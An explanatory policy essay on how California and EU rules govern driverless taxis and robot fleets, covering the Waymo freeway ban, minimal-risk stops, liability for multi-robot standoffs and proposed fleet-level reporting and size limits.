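
### California's rules and the freeway ban

California has two regulators for driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers, as CPUC (2026) explains in a letter approving a request from Waymo. The DMV can end a company's driverless service. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

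The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules for autonomous vehicles that the state adopted on 28 April 2026. Before applying to deploy cars commercially, a company has to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It also has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

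Fifty thousand miles without a failure is little evidence that a fleet will be safe. By the rule of three, a car with that record could still fail about once every 17,000 miles. At that rate, a thousand such cars each driving 150 miles a day would have about nine failures a day in total.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with a permit needs fresh approval for certain changes, including new areas, new types of road, new car models and different operating hours. A larger fleet is not one of the listed changes, although it is the change most likely to produce new group effects.

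The DMV can, however, reduce a fleet after problems appear. The same rules allow it to restrict a permit without suspending it, for example by:

- cutting the number of cars a company may run in an area each day
- excluding certain places, types of road or weather
- shortening the operating hours
- requiring a test driver or support worker in each car.

It can do this immediately if there is an imminent hazard, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can be completed.

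The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

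The DMV applied the ban to every car because every car could make the same mistake. That is sensible for vehicles with shared software, but the fault was individual, since a single car could make that mistake on an empty road. The ban may even worsen group effects elsewhere, because some trips that would have used a freeway will now add to traffic on city streets.

Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, two of them in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt to freeway rides was the second in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

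KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems. The rules require the company to submit data describing how it has done so. Those data may be difficult to obtain, because the order covers Waymo's driverless-testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Evidence from California freeways would therefore have to come from cars with a test driver, who might intervene before the car completes a mistake.

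The rule that comes closest to governing joint behaviour lets officials close an area to a company's cars in an emergency. Officials send the company a message, and within two minutes it has to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Some commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond the underlying state law, and the California DMV changed its definition to match that law. Companies also have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one such call went unanswered for 53 minutes.

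The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction. Cars stuck in gridlock can't follow the instruction, and cars that have lost their connection won't receive it. If three companies get the same message, they may all send their cars out by the same street.

### The EU's rules for machines and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including some whose behaviour changes as they learn. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of policy in the US, the EU and the UK, points out that the regulation makes exceptions for driverless cars and drones. The regulation therefore matters mainly for robots in warehouses, factories and similar places.

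The regulation requires that a failed connection not create a hazard when a machine is under wireless control. It also requires that a supervisor be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or move it to a safe position.

The law can also treat several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled so that they function as a whole. A warehouse fleet with a single planner could arguably qualify, and somebody would then have to assess the risks of the whole fleet. Separate fleets run by two companies in the same hall would not count as one machine.

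The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk AI can include AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Under the Act's original text, these duties would apply to AI built into products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original date is unreliable for planning.

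Perlo and colleagues complain that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlap confusingly. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep certain safety data for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. Keeping the data for a year would satisfy both, so this conflict seems manageable. A more serious limitation for groups of robots is that both laws mostly assess products one at a time.

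### Whether stopping in traffic should count as safe

California's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify where the car has to stop, so a car that stops in the middle lane can meet it. After the Wuhan outage, an industry insider quoted by 金融科技日报 said that the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check and that stopping was a deliberate safety strategy. On that view, around a hundred cars could block traffic while working as designed.

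Smith would put his minimum standard in SAE J3016, the engineering standard that California's rules cite for levels of automation. He also argues that the present wording makes some cars look more capable than they are. He thinks a car waiting for remote assistance belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, but arguably at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

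A car labelled level 3 depends on someone who can take over. California's rules define this person as sitting in the driver's seat, and a robotaxi has nobody there. A company whose cars regularly paused in traffic could therefore lose the legal basis for running them without a driver.

The argument for a minimum standard is that a car stopped in traffic endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it. As long as such a stop counts as a success, a company has less reason to pay for a second connection, a map stored in the car or a larger battery reserve. The harm also grows with the size of the fleet, because several stopped cars can close a road that one would only narrow.

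Operators can reply that a car doesn't always have a better place to go. Tunnels and elevated roads may have no hard shoulder, and parked cars may fill the kerb. Moving can also be more dangerous than stopping. If the next exit is a kilometre away, a car at 30 km/h would have to drive for two minutes to reach it, possibly with a broken sensor. A fleet can also run out of space, since a hundred cars that each need seven metres of kerb would fill 700 metres.

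Smith's comparison with a human driver answers part of this objection. A person whose engine fails in a tunnel also stops in the lane, and nobody would call that bad driving. A workable minimum requirement could therefore depend on what the car can still do. A car that can steer and detect its surroundings would have to leave the lane. Any other car could stop where it is, but the company would have to report the stop and remove the car within a set time. The requirement to leave the lane would have applied to at least one car in Wuhan, which later pulled off the main carriageway. Someone would still have to check afterwards whether a stopped car could have moved.

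### Who pays when no machine was faulty

Suppose a hospital's robot and a parcel company's robot meet in a corridor and both stop. They block a stretcher, and the delay harms the patient. Each robot worked as designed and would have caused no trouble alone.

To win a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Causation is fairly simple here. The stretcher would have got through if either robot had backed away, so each robot's behaviour was a cause. The dispute would be about whether the companies took reasonable care. A company can be negligent even if its robot worked as designed, because it should have foreseen meeting other companies' robots and planned for it. News reports of earlier standoffs strengthen this argument, since they make the risk easier to foresee.

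Causation is harder to prove when more machines are involved. Suppose ten robots from ten companies block an emergency exit, and any three would have been enough. Each company can argue that its robot made no difference, because the exit would have been blocked without it. Courts sometimes relax the usual test for causation in such cases, but victims can't count on it. The same difficulty arises when hundreds of cars each add a little to a traffic jam, which is a good reason to regulate congestion in advance instead of leaving it to lawsuits.

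Under product liability, the patient would have to show that a robot was defective, not that a company was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used together with it. It is an open question whether two robots with unrelated owners are "used together" when they share a corridor.

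If both companies are liable, many legal systems let the victim claim the full amount from either. Suppose a court sets damages at €90,000 and assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to the hospital and one-third to the parcel company. The patient can collect the full €90,000 from the hospital, which then has to recover €30,000 from the parcel company. If the parcel company is bankrupt, the hospital bears that loss instead of the patient.

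Some countries name a responsible party in advance. In Germany, the keeper (roughly, the owner) of a level 4 vehicle is liable for injuries regardless of fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility to an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator. Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable overlooks the manufacturer, the operator and whoever updated the software. But an injured person benefits from having one obvious party to claim from, and that party can claim against the others later. The German and British rules cover only road vehicles, so they would not help a patient injured by a robot in a hospital corridor.

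Each of these claims needs evidence from both machines. California's definition of a data recorder for driverless cars covers the 30 seconds before a collision, but a standoff may last an hour without a collision. California also requires a company that tests driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, whether it has ten cars or a thousand.

### Gaps in the rules and proposals to fill them

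Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps in safety policy. There is no suitable certification process for robots that can move freely between homes, shops and public places, and it is unclear who would run one. Few reliable tests of such robots exist, and no law requires developers to use them. Rules on monitoring robots after deployment are vague, for instance about who should do it. Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory certification and clearer liability. They also warn about economic and social effects such as job losses.

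Filling these gaps could still fail to cover joint behaviour, because the two robots in the corridor could both pass certification. Perlo and colleagues recommend more research on groups of robots and mention a swarm that gets stuck and runs people over while trying to free itself. They do not propose a specific legal requirement for groups.

Fleet-level incident reporting would be an easy first step. California already requires reports of vehicle immobilisations, but it counts only stops in a live lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then continues by itself doesn't count. Many of the stoppages during the San Francisco blackout were probably of this kind.

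A fleet-level report would state how many cars stopped at the same time, where, for how long and whether the stops had a common cause. Regulators would also have to match reports from different companies by time and place, because each company in a standoff has records only of its own cars. Smith wants Waymo to go further and explain publicly what happened in each case, what it still doesn't know and when it has made the promised changes.

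Emergency plans need to state how many requests for remote assistance the staff can answer at once, which is what mattered in the blackout. Current rules don't clearly require this. California's safety case has to describe remote assistance, including response times, and how the company tests its plans for incidents, but the listed items don't include the number of simultaneous requests. Smith cites a late 2024 recommendation to plan for emergencies, made by a now-disbanded committee that advised the US transport department. He wants local officials involved because they are often well informed but have little power.

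Limits on fleet size address group effects most directly, but they also have the most serious drawbacks. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, keeping them off the road could lead to more injuries. A limit for each company doesn't control the total, since ten companies with 500 cars each put 5,000 cars on the same streets. A limit on the total would favour the companies that arrived first.

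A better limit might depend on how much help a company can provide. If its staff can answer *R* requests an hour, and each car sends *q* requests an hour in a bad emergency, the queue does not keep growing as long as the number of cars in the affected area is at most

*N* = *R*/*q*.

With 600 answers an hour and two requests per car, the limit would be 300 cars. The company could raise the limit by hiring staff or by making its cars need less help. Regulators would have to base *q* on a drill or a past emergency rather than an ordinary day.
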